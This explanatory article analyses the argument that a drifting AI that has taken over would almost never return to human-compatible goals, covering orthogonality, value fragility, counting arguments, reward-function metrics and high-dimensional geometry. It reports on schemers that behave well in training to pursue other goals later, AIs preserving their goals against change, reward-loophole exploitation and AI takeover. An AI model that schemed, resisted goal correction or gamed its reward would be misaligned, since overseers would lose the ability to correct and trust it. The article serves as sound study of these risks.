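# Random-walk models of AI value drift and how many goals would let humans survive

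## The argument that a drifting AI would not come back to human values

Value drift is change over time in the goals that an agent pursues. Human societies go through it, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that AI systems could too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the usual worry, under the name "goal drift", that people control the early AIs and direct them towards human values, but later AIs end up with goals that humans would not endorse. In a bleaker version, an AI with the wrong goals has already taken power, nobody can correct it, and its goals keep changing. According to one argument, they would almost never change into goals that humans could live with, because such goals are a minute part of all the goals an AI could have, and unguided change has next to no chance of reaching them.

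### Goals, misalignment and takeover

The usual way to make a goal precise is with a utility function, which gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, call this a value function and illustrate it with a railway junction. Two trains approach, and an AI controls two switches, so there are four possible states. The humans give 0.9 to the state in which both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two states in which one train turns needlessly, and 0 to the state in which both trains turn and crash.

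An agent can rarely pick an outcome directly. It picks actions whose results are uncertain, and it ranks them by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. New information can change this ranking without changing how much the agent values each outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Someone who hears that the shop has run out of orange juice has less reason to drive there, but likes orange juice as much as before. Value drift would require a change in how much the person likes orange juice, so an agent that only revises its plans after learning something has not drifted.

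An AI is misaligned when its utility function departs from human values in a way that matters, and even a small departure can matter. In the junction example, Cross and colleagues describe an AI that agrees exactly with the humans on three of the four states but gives the crash a value of 1.0. If it optimises for those values, it crashes the trains. A goal that is close to human values but wrong in a way that matters is a near miss. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the alignment problem as how to make sure that AI systems reliably understand and carry out what humans intend, without harmful side effects. Mild failures already occur in reinforcement learning, where a system sometimes exploits a loophole in its scoring rule to get a high score without doing the task.

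The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, uses "takeover" as shorthand for total human disempowerment. The term does not specify whether humans survive.

### Why intelligence does not settle the goal

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. It is the standard reply to the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would notice that its goal was foolish and adopt a better one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis in its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which an agent could use to count sand grains as well as to relieve suffering. Bostrom allows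 some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the thesis on the *Orthogonality* page of their supplement. They start with a mind that could work out how to make large numbers of tiny titanium cubes if someone paid it enough. The calculations are the same whatever the motive, so another mind is possible in which they drive action directly, with no payment or further purpose. Such a mind could pass a written ethics exam, but its answers would not affect what it did, because its actions would follow from a different calculation.

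Arbital's encyclopaedia entry *Orthogonality Thesis* limits the thesis to a claim about which AI designs are possible. These include AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that the thesis does not cover which goals are easy or hard to create. An argument about where a drifting AI is likely to end up therefore needs another source for its probabilities.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) describes how the orthogonality thesis could fail. Objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to compel the agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three claims hold. He pictures an AI's changing final goal as a trajectory through the space of possible goals,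 an idea he credits to Stuart Armstrong. Most points in that space are possible resting places if orthogonality holds, but only one is if the three moral claims hold. The number could also fall somewhere in between, or the trajectory might never settle.

### The argument in five premises

The drift argument uses this picture of a moving point and adds claims about how large the target is and how the point moves. The full argument, assembled from its sources, has five premises.

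1. Goals can be placed in a space with distances and volumes, so that two goals can be near or far apart and a set of goals can be large or small.
2. Human-compatible goals fill a tiny share of that space.
3. After takeover the AI's drift is undirected: nothing pulls its goals towards human-compatible ones, or towards any others.
4. The drifting AI stays coherent and capable, so that it effectively pursues whatever goal it has at the time.
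5. Goals outside the human-compatible share are fatal to humans when a dominant AI pursues them.

The space in premise 1 is goal space, the set of all goals an AI could have. Defining distance in this space requires a metric, which gives the distance between any two goals. The claim that some goals make up a tiny share of the space depends on a measure, which gives the size or probability of a set of goals. The simplest model of undirected drift is a random walk, a process that moves by independent random steps with no preferred direction.

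Suppose, for illustration, that human-compatible goals made up one billionth of goal space, and that the AI had drifted long enough for its chance of being in any region to equal that region's share of the space. The chance that it held a human-compatible goal at a given moment would then be one in a billion. This follows from the premises about the space, the human-compatible share and the drift. The prediction that people would die also needs the argument's other two premises, that the AI stays coherent as it drifts and that most alien goals are deadly to people. An AI that lost its coherence might hold a terrible goal without pursuing it effectively, and if most alien goals were harmless, it would matter much less that the AI never returned to human-compatible ones.

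### "Value is Fragile"

Much of the argument's force comes from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), a short essay from the blog Overcoming Bias. It argues that a future not shaped by goals inherited, reliably and in detail, from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". Its best-known example is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks the human dislike of doing the same thing again and again. Such a mind might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. Humans would regard that future as empty, even though the mind shared nearly all their values.

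Yudkowsky gives two more examples of this kind. One is a mind that values the feelings people enjoy but does not require them to be about anything, so it feels as if it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The other keeps every human value except the value of experience itself. It makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admits to not knowing whether such a mind is possible. The conclusion is more careful than its reputation suggests: there is more than one value whose omission alone would ruin the future, but not every omission would. In a companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky lists values whose individual loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value, with sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top.

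The essay asserts something close to premise 2, the tiny share. It says that the vast majority of possible expected-utility maximisers would explore only as far as doing so served their goals, then repeatedly exploit the best option they had found. The human need for novelty would be an accident of evolution that few other minds share. Yudkowsky offers little direct support for this in the essay and says that a full defence would draw on three-quarters of the preceding blog posts. On premise 1, the essay describes value as having dimensions and says that disturbing it in the wrong one causes harm, but it gives no rule for measuring anything. Other writers use the same spatial language just as loosely. Bostrom pictures all human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill close together. The LessWrong entry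 *orthogonality thesis* says that human beings occupy a tiny volume of that space. Both statements are about minds, so applying them to goals requires the further assumption that goals suited to humans are as rare as minds built like human ones.

Yudkowsky writes that changing away from human morals for the better "rather than entropy" requires a criterion of improvement, and that only human brains contain that criterion. He is describing how a change would look by human standards if those standards did not guide it. He does not claim that an AI's goals wander. The paperclip maximiser in the essay keeps the same goal throughout, always choosing whichever action leads to the most paperclips.

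### How fragile?

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, has asked how fragile human value is, and was not persuaded that any gap between an AI's values and the true ones would mean losing everything of value. The examples of this fragility involve a person writing human values down by hand and leaving out a whole component, such as boredom or consciousness, which is like describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. Modern machine-learning systems also have an imperfect impression of faces, but what they produce usually looks like a face. If an AI learned human values in a similar way, its mistakes might be similarly mild, and its future might still strike humans as a utopia, though not the best one possible.

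Grace also objected that the fragility argument seems to assume a sudden takeover by an AI whose values then stay fixed. If AI systems gained influence slowly, people could keep correcting them, and the outcome would depend on whether the corrections kept ahead of the systems' growing influence. The drift argument avoids this objection because it assumes the takeover from the start. The earlier doubt about faces still applies, because an AI that has learned an approximation of human values might start quite near them, and a random walk takes time to get far from its starting point.

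A reviewer of the debate that followed thought that the two sides were often answering different questions. The reviewer treated fragility as a measure of how much the worth of the outcome changes when the main actors' motives change a little, given a starting point and a process. The answer depends on which changes one considers and on what happens afterwards. Changing how a learning system is trained is different from changing the utility function of a finished maximiser, and an agent that pursues a flawed goal moderately may do less damage than one that pursues it to the limit. Another participant replied that the process could be left out if people said what they meant by distance, since two goals that seem close in human terms may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation. The question is then under which metrics value is fragile. To support premise 1, someone would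 have to specify a metric instead of using distance as a figure of speech.

Cross and colleagues have proved a mathematical version of the fragility claim. In several simple models, they show that catastrophic near misses exist even when training guarantees close agreement with human values. This leaves Grace's question open because, as they point out, the proof does not show how likely training is to produce such a near miss. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over value functions, which their models do not include.

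Grace later examined the wider case in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The first step in that case, as Grace outlines it, is that superhuman AI systems would probably be goal-directed. One reason given is that coherence arguments, according to which inconsistent preferences work against an agent's own interests, may imply that a partly goal-directed system becomes more goal-directed over time. This is the closest published argument to premise 4, and Grace presents it in order to look for weaknesses in it.

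### Self-modification and idiosyncratic preferences

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes closest to describing how a powerful AI's goals would change. Responding to the hope that an AI able to edit itself would repair its own bad values, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would use its present preferences to choose its future ones. They compare it with humans, whom evolution shaped to spread their genes. People who reflect on what they want do not decide to spend their lives in sperm and egg donor clinics. They change in ways that appeal to them as they already are, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with alien preferences to do the same. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of the supplement, argues that an AI will fix what it considers flaws, and that an AI that does not care about human welfare probably has no desire to start caring.

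The two authors argue that small chance differences in the early thinking of a self-modifying AI could let many different idiosyncratic preferences win out over the rest. They compare this to people they know who trace their adult outlook to a particular thought they had one day at about the age of six, and who might never have had that thought on another day. Even a value that developers had managed to instil might not last. For example, an AI with something like curiosity could conclude that the impulse was a crude substitute for calculating what information is worth, and replace it with the calculation.

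This differs from a random walk because the AI's current preferences steer the change at each step. The supplement predicts that the process will end in a reflective equilibrium, a state in which the AI's core preferences hardly change. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will see that wanting this leads to more such cheesecakes, and will keep the preference. The supplement therefore claims only that nothing pulls a self-modifying AI towards human values. Premise 3, that nothing pulls it towards anything, is a stronger claim and a reconstruction of the argument.

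Bostrom's paper is even further from premise 3. It argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. He lists exceptions, such as an agent that alters its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Häggström adds a case of blackmail in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it comes across, but offers a mountain of paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. The maximiser agrees because doing so leads to more paperclips. Unlike the steps of a random walk, these changes are made for reasons. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal describe another kind of drift, in which developers catch the drift they can detect while undetectable drift accumulates.

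The supplement does support premise 4. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more intelligence.

### Sharing human values and leaving humans alive

The remaining premise, premise 5, uses the phrase "human-compatible" ambiguously. It can refer to the shared-values region, the goals whose pursuit would give a future that humans would judge good on reflection. It can also refer to the survivable region, the goals under which a dominant AI would leave at least some humans alive. Whether a drifting AI would come to share human values is a separate question from whether it would kill everyone.

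The goals that would let humans survive only partly overlap with the goals that fit human values. Häggström recounts a proposal from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that applies if the best use of the universe is to fill it with whatever matter produces the most pleasure. Under the proposal, almost all of the accessible universe would go to that purpose and humans would keep the Milky Way. An AI that carried out this plan for its own reasons would give a hundred billion galaxies to a goal that most people do not hold, but human civilisation could go on for billions of years. A future could also be good by human standards and contain no human beings. *Value is Fragile* describes a galactic civilisation of strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits as what the future looks like if things go right.

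Yudkowsky's essay is about the shared-values region. It concerns what the future would be worth, and its boredom example does not depend on anyone being killed. Even if the essay is right that few goals lead to a worthwhile future, it does not follow that few goals leave people alive. The argument needs the second claim to conclude that people would die, and evidence for the first does not establish it. Yudkowsky and Soares touch on this gap in a dialogue about whether alien minds might spare a tiny fraction of their wealth for things that others care about.

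The support for premise 5 comes mainly from Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals. Even an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats to itself, and Bostrom notes that humans may be threats and are certainly physical resources. Such an AI might cooperate with people while that served its goal, but it would destroy them once it expected that doing so would let it calculate more digits.

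## Measuring distance and volume among goals

Premise 1 assigns distances and volumes to goals, which requires choosing a metric to define "near human values" and a measure to define "almost never". Both choices depend on how one writes down a goal.

### Four representations of a goal

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. One way to compare two networks' goals is to compare their weights. A more abstract way is to list a reward for every possible outcome, as the humans at the railway junction did. A goal can also be a description, such as an English sentence or a program that computes the reward. Finally, one can ignore the AI's internal workings and define its goal as the behaviour it would produce in every situation.

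How far apart two networks are depends on whether one compares their weights or their behaviour. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on other data. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new examples, yet their weights were usually quite close to those of normally trained networks, one of which got 98.5% of new examples right. The published map of these networks reduces a huge number of dimensions to two, so it shows the distances only roughly. Networks with very different weights can also behave identically, because reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, can change the list of weights a great deal without changing the output.

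A small change to a goal's description can also have a large or small effect on the outcome. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that putting a minus sign in front of a specification of human values is essentially a one-bit change, yet an AI optimising the result would aim for the worst possible outcome. By contrast, if an AI loses points according to the square of the gap between a room's temperature and 20 degrees, changing the 20 to 20.1 makes it keep the room only a tenth of a degree too warm.

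The effect of a small change to an AI's goal can depend on how much of something the AI can make. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned, but Thorstad sees no reason to call it dangerous. If its formula gives each cup 0.001 points too many and the points never level off, the formula is almost right, but its score for a world with a trillion cups is a billion points too high. At that scale the tea could outweigh everything else, which Thorstad calls rapid swamping and treats as a much stronger kind of misalignment.

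Belrose and Pope argue that an agent's goal cannot change without changing what the agent would do in some possible scenario, so comparing complete records of behaviour would miss nothing of practical importance. But people only see part of an agent's record. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which an agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves. In new levels with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Its goal was hard to tell apart from the intended one by success in training alone.

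### Three metrics on reward functions

The rewards representation has the best-developed mathematics. A reward function R gives a number to each outcome, and the most familiar metric on such functions is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between two lists of rewards. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, explain why this metric works badly. Suppose two outcomes have rewards R = (3, 4). Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes no preference, so R and 1000R rank all policies (rules for what to do in each situation) alike, but their Euclidean distance is 4,995. Meanwhile, 0.001R and −0.001R are only 0.01 apart, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

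A second metric takes the largest difference on any single outcome. It comes with a useful guarantee. Let U be the true utility function and V a proxy that is within ε of U on every outcome. Let x be the best outcome according to U, and y the outcome that an AI chooses by maximising V. Then:

V(y) ≥ V(x) ≥ U(x) − ε, because y maximises V and the two functions differ by at most ε at x.

U(y) ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(x) − 2ε, because they also differ by at most ε at y.

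The AI's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best option in true utility, however hard it optimises. This is compatible with the claim that value is fragile. At the railway junction, the AI and the humans disagreed only about the crash, but they disagreed by 1, the maximum on a scale from 0 to 1, so the AI was never close to human values by this metric. If the crash were one of a million states and the AI was wrong only about it, the average error would be one in a million, but the maximum difference would still be 1 and a maximiser would still choose the crash. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom likewise disagrees enormously with humans about a future of endless repetition. Goodhart effects, where a proxy that works in ordinary conditions fails at extreme scores, also require a large error somewhere.

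Maximum difference still has the problem of scale, because it puts R far from 1000R but puts 0.001R close to −0.001R. The 2ε guarantee holds for 0.001R and −0.001R, but it is useless because the loss it permits is larger than the whole range of rewards.

Skalse and colleagues designed a family of metrics called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) to avoid this. The metrics assume an agent that moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward at each move, with later rewards counting for less. J(π) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from following a policy π. Computing the distance between two reward functions takes three steps.

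1. Remove differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies. One such difference is potential shaping, which pays the agent a bonus for entering a state and charges it a matching amount for leaving. Along any path the bonuses and charges cancel, apart from a term for the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Another is moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. A linear function sends all the variants of a reward function to a single representative. One suitable function scores each action by how much better it is than following a fixed reference policy.
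2. Divide the representative by its size, so that R and 1000R become the same function. A reward function that rates all policies equally becomes zero at the first step and stays there.
3. Measure the distance between the two results with an ordinary metric, such as the Euclidean one.

After these steps, two reward functions are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies alike. STARC is therefore a pseudometric, since different functions can have zero distance. If the Euclidean norm is used for both the division and the distance, 0.001R and −0.001R end up at opposite points on the unit sphere, at the maximum distance of 2.

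The distance also limits how much an AI can lose by using the wrong reward function. Suppose R₁ is the true reward function and R₂ the proxy, and the AI switches from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that R₂ rates at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues prove that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ C × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where d is the STARC distance and C is a constant that does not depend on the two reward functions. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant: some switch that R₂ approves of always costs at least that much. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other metric with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors, and so does the angle between the two reward functions after the irrelevant differences have gone. The angles between randomly chosen goals matter a good deal for the drift argument.

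Skalse and colleagues also tested the metrics on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments. A standard STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier metrics. In a simulated robot-arm task, they used sampling to estimate how far other reward functions were from the original. The estimate for a harmlessly reshaped version was 0.90, although its true distance was zero. The estimates were 1.26 for a version with a second, decoy target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact reverse of the original. They were in the right order, but the gap between the nearly right version with the decoy and the random reward was small.

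So premise 1 holds up, at least for reward functions in an environment with finitely many states and actions, but its support for the drift argument is limited in two ways. First, STARC distances depend on the environment. Two goals might agree about everything an AI can do today but disagree about what it could do with future technology, and a dominant AI would presumably invent a lot. Second, the bound limits the loss only as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. Suppose that humans value the best future they could have at 1, extinction at 0 and the worst future at −99. Going from the best future to extinction would then be a loss of only 1% of the range, so a goal would have to be very close to human values before the bound could rule out extinction.

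### Uniform, simplicity-weighted and training-weighted measures

Working out how probable a region of goal space is requires a probability distribution, even with a good metric. The obvious choice is a uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to regions of equal size, but none exists when rewards can be any number, because the space is infinite. Dividing each reward function by its magnitude, as STARC does, turns the space into something like the surface of a sphere, where a uniform distribution does exist. Someone still has to choose the states and actions, which determine the sphere.

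*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and the problem is to find the probability that a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than a side of the triangle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method chooses uniformly from a different set of possibilities, and the problem doesn't specify which method to use.

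Another option is to weight goals by simplicity, giving more probability to goals with shorter descriptions. Joe Carlsmith writes in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what the word means and in what sense training favours it. One definition, which Carlsmith credits to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down. That length depends on the programming language.

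The third option is to weight each goal by how often training would produce it. This is the measure that matters for a newly trained AI, but nobody can calculate it for an advanced system, which is largely why people use the other two.

Suppose the world contains twenty resources and a goal is a list of the ones an AI tries to take. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible lists. Suppose also that people survive if the AI leaves ten particular resources alone. The safe lists are those that omit all ten, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them.

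- If every list is equally likely, the safe lists have a probability of 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%.
- If every length from 0 to 20 is equally likely, and so is every list of a given length, their probability is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Short lists now count for more, and a short list often misses the ten resources people need.
- If the probability of a length halves with each extra resource, which is a crude preference for simple goals, the safe lists have a probability of about 66%.

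Much of the last figure comes from the empty list, the goal of an AI that wants to take nothing. Without it, the share is still about a third. The same 1,024 goals are a tiny share under the first measure and a large share under the third, and none of the three measures depends on which resources people need. Simple goals aren't always safe, either, because in a language with a short word for "everything", the goal of taking all twenty resources would be among the simplest.

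### The counting argument and its critics

A counting argument claims that there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, one should expect an X. The version that Belrose and Pope attack comes from Carlsmith's report and concerns schemers, AIs that behave well in training in order to pursue some other goal later. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, while almost any goal would give a schemer a reason to score well. There are therefore "more" schemers, and one should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith puts more trust in what he calls a hazy version, which says only that training seems to have many ways to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* applies the same form of argument to survival: goals that let people live fill a tiny part of goal space, so the AI's goal is probably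 somewhere else. This adds a probability to premise 2 of the drift argument.

Belrose and Pope answer with a parody, in which a network learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has more than 430 million digits. The network is trained on 992 worked examples. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gives nonsense for the other pairs, and the share that gets even half of the other pairs right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. If counting functions were a reliable guide, the network would memorise its examples and learn nothing about addition. Real networks trained on this task learn to add pairs that were not in their training examples, and larger networks usually generalise better, even though they can represent more bad functions.

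Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for dice because people make dice to land evenly on their faces. But if it is applied to the angle at which a die comes to rest, it predicts that dice will often stop balanced on a corner. Elsewhere, Belrose has objected to goal-counting by asking how anyone had established a measure on mind-space "that isn't totally arbitrary". Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal separate from its behaviour. In their view, talk of goals is a way of summarising behaviour. They put the chance that future AIs will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less.

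Hubinger and others replied that one should count settings of a network's weights, which the parody does not do. Training adjusts the weights, and many different settings can compute the same function. Suppose a network is a program of 1,000 bits, in which the general rule for addition takes up 100 bits, a table of the training answers takes up 600, and any leftover bits can hold anything. There are then 2⁹⁰⁰ programs that add correctly and at most 2⁴⁰⁰ that use the table, whatever answers they give for new pairs. Counted this way, learning to add is overwhelmingly likely, and networks do learn to add. Counting programs this way is much the same as favouring simple ones.

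The reply shows that counting can be a valid method, but not that a correct count favours misaligned goals. One participant in the discussion argued that it does, because a program that sets the goal to whatever happens to be in the computer's memory is shorter than a program that specifies helpfulness, and almost anything in memory would be a bad goal. Another participant answered that once some goals are much more probable than others, counting goals doesn't show which ones are likely. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, nearly all the possible values of its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6.

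The same participant cited a video-game experiment in which an agent trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this, although astronomically many stranger goals would have fit those games equally well. The experiment is good evidence against naive counting in simple systems, but weaker evidence about a system capable of scheming, which could collect the coin in training whatever its goals were.

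In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one reader accepted that the right measure is uncertain but argued that the choice hardly matters, because friendly goals would occupy a very small fraction of almost any sample space unless someone had put very specific information into it. The post's author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments and open to the same objection. The author noted that a vanishingly small fraction of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. The author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how people actually train AI systems.

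The comparison helps most with AIs fresh from training, because training, like evolution, is a selection process. Undirected drift by definition is not, so a defender of the drift argument can accept everything Belrose and Pope say about training and still expect the AI to wander into the larger region later. But the defender has to address the question of which region is larger.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a related argument precise by counting bits. In their model, a very capable agent maximises a designer's proxy for the true reward function. They prove that, to keep expected performance above a safety threshold, the proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about the true rewards. Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent can deliberately bring about a given outcome, using the outcome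 for which that average is highest. D grows with the gap between the threshold and the performance an agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward function. If the threshold is 0.5, performance under an arbitrary reward function is 0.001 and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs about 4 million bits. The bound is divided by p because most of the safe outcomes a designer could name would turn out to be impossible, so the designer would have to supply a huge number of alternatives.

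The theorem also has a built-in measure. It assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about any other. Such a model can't represent a rule like "keep people alive", which affects the rewards of billions of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and prove a second theorem in which outcomes fall into groups that share a reward. They argue that the bound would stay large because outcomes similar enough to share a reward will tend to be possible or impossible together. That is plausible for small groups, but a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a group as broad as "people are alive", so dividing by p would add almost nothing to the bound.

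The model is even less informative about an AI whose drift has erased every trace of human values. Such an AI would be maximising what Marklund and colleagues call an uninformed reward function. They assume the result would be nearly worthless in the cases they have in mind, because a superintelligent agent would rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. This may well be right, but it is an assumption of the model, and very close to the conclusion that the drift argument is meant to establish.

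If an AI's goals really do drift, the rule for each random step determines how likely each goal is in the long run, and those probabilities can serve as the measure. In the example with twenty resources, suppose that at each step the AI picks one resource at random, adding it to the list if it is absent and removing it if it is present. Over a long period, the AI will hold a safe list about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that at each step it tosses a fair coin, adding a random missing resource on heads and removing a random listed one on tails. Heads has no effect when the list is full, and tails has none when it is empty. The AI will then hold a safe list about 9% of the time. Both rules are random and neither refers to human needs, but the second produces a safe list roughly ninety times as often.

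## Why random goals in many dimensions are nearly unrelated

If goals are directions in a space of many dimensions, two goals picked at random are almost certain to be nearly at right angles to each other. This near-orthogonality is the best mathematical support for the claim that a drifting AI would end up with goals unrelated to human ones. It is different from the orthogonality thesis, which is about which goals can go with which levels of intelligence.

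### Angles between random directions

Suppose that humans like or dislike each of 1,000 features of the world, and that a separate coin toss decides whether an AI agrees with them about each one. Each goal is then a list of 1,000 numbers, with +1 for a like and −1 for a dislike. The cosine of the angle between the two lists is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by 1,000. It is 1 if the AI agrees with humans about everything, −1 if it disagrees about everything, and 0 if it agrees about exactly half, which puts the two lists at right angles. The AI will usually agree with humans about 470 to 530 features, so the cosine will usually lie between −0.06 and 0.06. A cosine above 0.5 would require agreement about more than 750 features.

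Likes and dislikes of varying strength give the same result. An arrow of length 1 in n dimensions has n coordinates, which are its cosines with the n perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these cosines add up to 1. If the arrow points in a random direction, no axis is special, so each squared cosine is 1/n on average. Positive and negative cosines are equally likely, so the cosine with any one axis has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. Human values can serve as one of the axes, so the same mean and standard deviation describe how far a random goal agrees with them.

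Large cosines become rare very quickly as the number of dimensions, n, grows. The directions whose cosine with a given direction exceeds t form a cap on the unit sphere, and Keith Ball proves in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* that this cap covers at most exp(−nt²/2) of the surface. The proof compares volumes. Joining every point of the cap to the sphere's centre makes a cone, and the cone's share of the solid ball equals the cap's share of the surface. If t is no more than about 0.71, the cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − t²). The smaller ball has (1 − t²)^(n/2) times the volume of the original, which is at most exp(−nt²/2). For t = 0.5 the smaller radius is about 0.87, so each extra dimension lowers the smaller ball's share of the volume, and therefore this limit on the cap's share, by about 13%.

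The exponential bound is loose in low dimensions. For n = 10 and t = 0.5 it allows 29%, but the true figure is 5.9%. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact distribution, in which the probability of an angle θ is proportional to (sin θ)^(n−2). In two dimensions every angle is equally likely. In higher dimensions the distribution peaks at 90 degrees, and the peak gets narrower as n grows. Adding up the probabilities of all angles below 60 degrees, where the cosine is above 0.5, gives these figures:

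| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Chance of a cosine above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 5.9% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.10 | about 5 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | about 1 in 10⁶⁴ |

Researchers use these results to judge whether a similarity could be due to chance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search systems that represent each text as a list of 768 numbers, calculates that over 99.7% of random pairs of such lists would have a cosine between −0.108 and 0.108.

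Even a large collection of random goals would contain no close matches. Cai and colleagues also give a formula for the smallest angle among many random directions. For a million directions in 1,000 dimensions, which make about 500 billion pairs, it implies that the closest pair would typically have a cosine of only about 0.22, or an angle of 77 degrees.

### What this means for distances between rewards

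The first two steps of the STARC calculation turn a reward function into a direction by removing differences that cannot affect the agent's choices and then dividing by size. In an environment with S states and A actions in each state, these directions lie in a space of S × (A − 1) dimensions (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Skalse and colleagues tested their metrics in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, which gives 96 dimensions. If all directions are equally likely, the cosine between two random reward functions in such an environment has a standard deviation of about 0.1.

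Two arrows of length 1 at right angles have tips √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Skalse and Abate halve the distance so that its maximum is 1 instead of 2. The halved distance is √((1 − cosine)/2), so orthogonal reward functions are √2/2 ≈ 0.71 apart.

Skalse and Abate give a different figure in an appendix to another paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They write that orthogonal reward functions are about 0.5 apart, and that almost all reward functions have a distance close to 0.5. This conflicts with the paper's own definition, which is the same halved distance. Under that definition, 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, and in 1,000 dimensions only about one random pair in 10⁶⁴ would be that close. The figure of 0.5 would be right if the distance were the angle divided by 180 degrees. It is also the correct halved distance between an ordinary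 reward function and a trivial one, which rates all policies equally and so sits at the centre of the sphere. For two random goals, the halved formula gives about 0.71.

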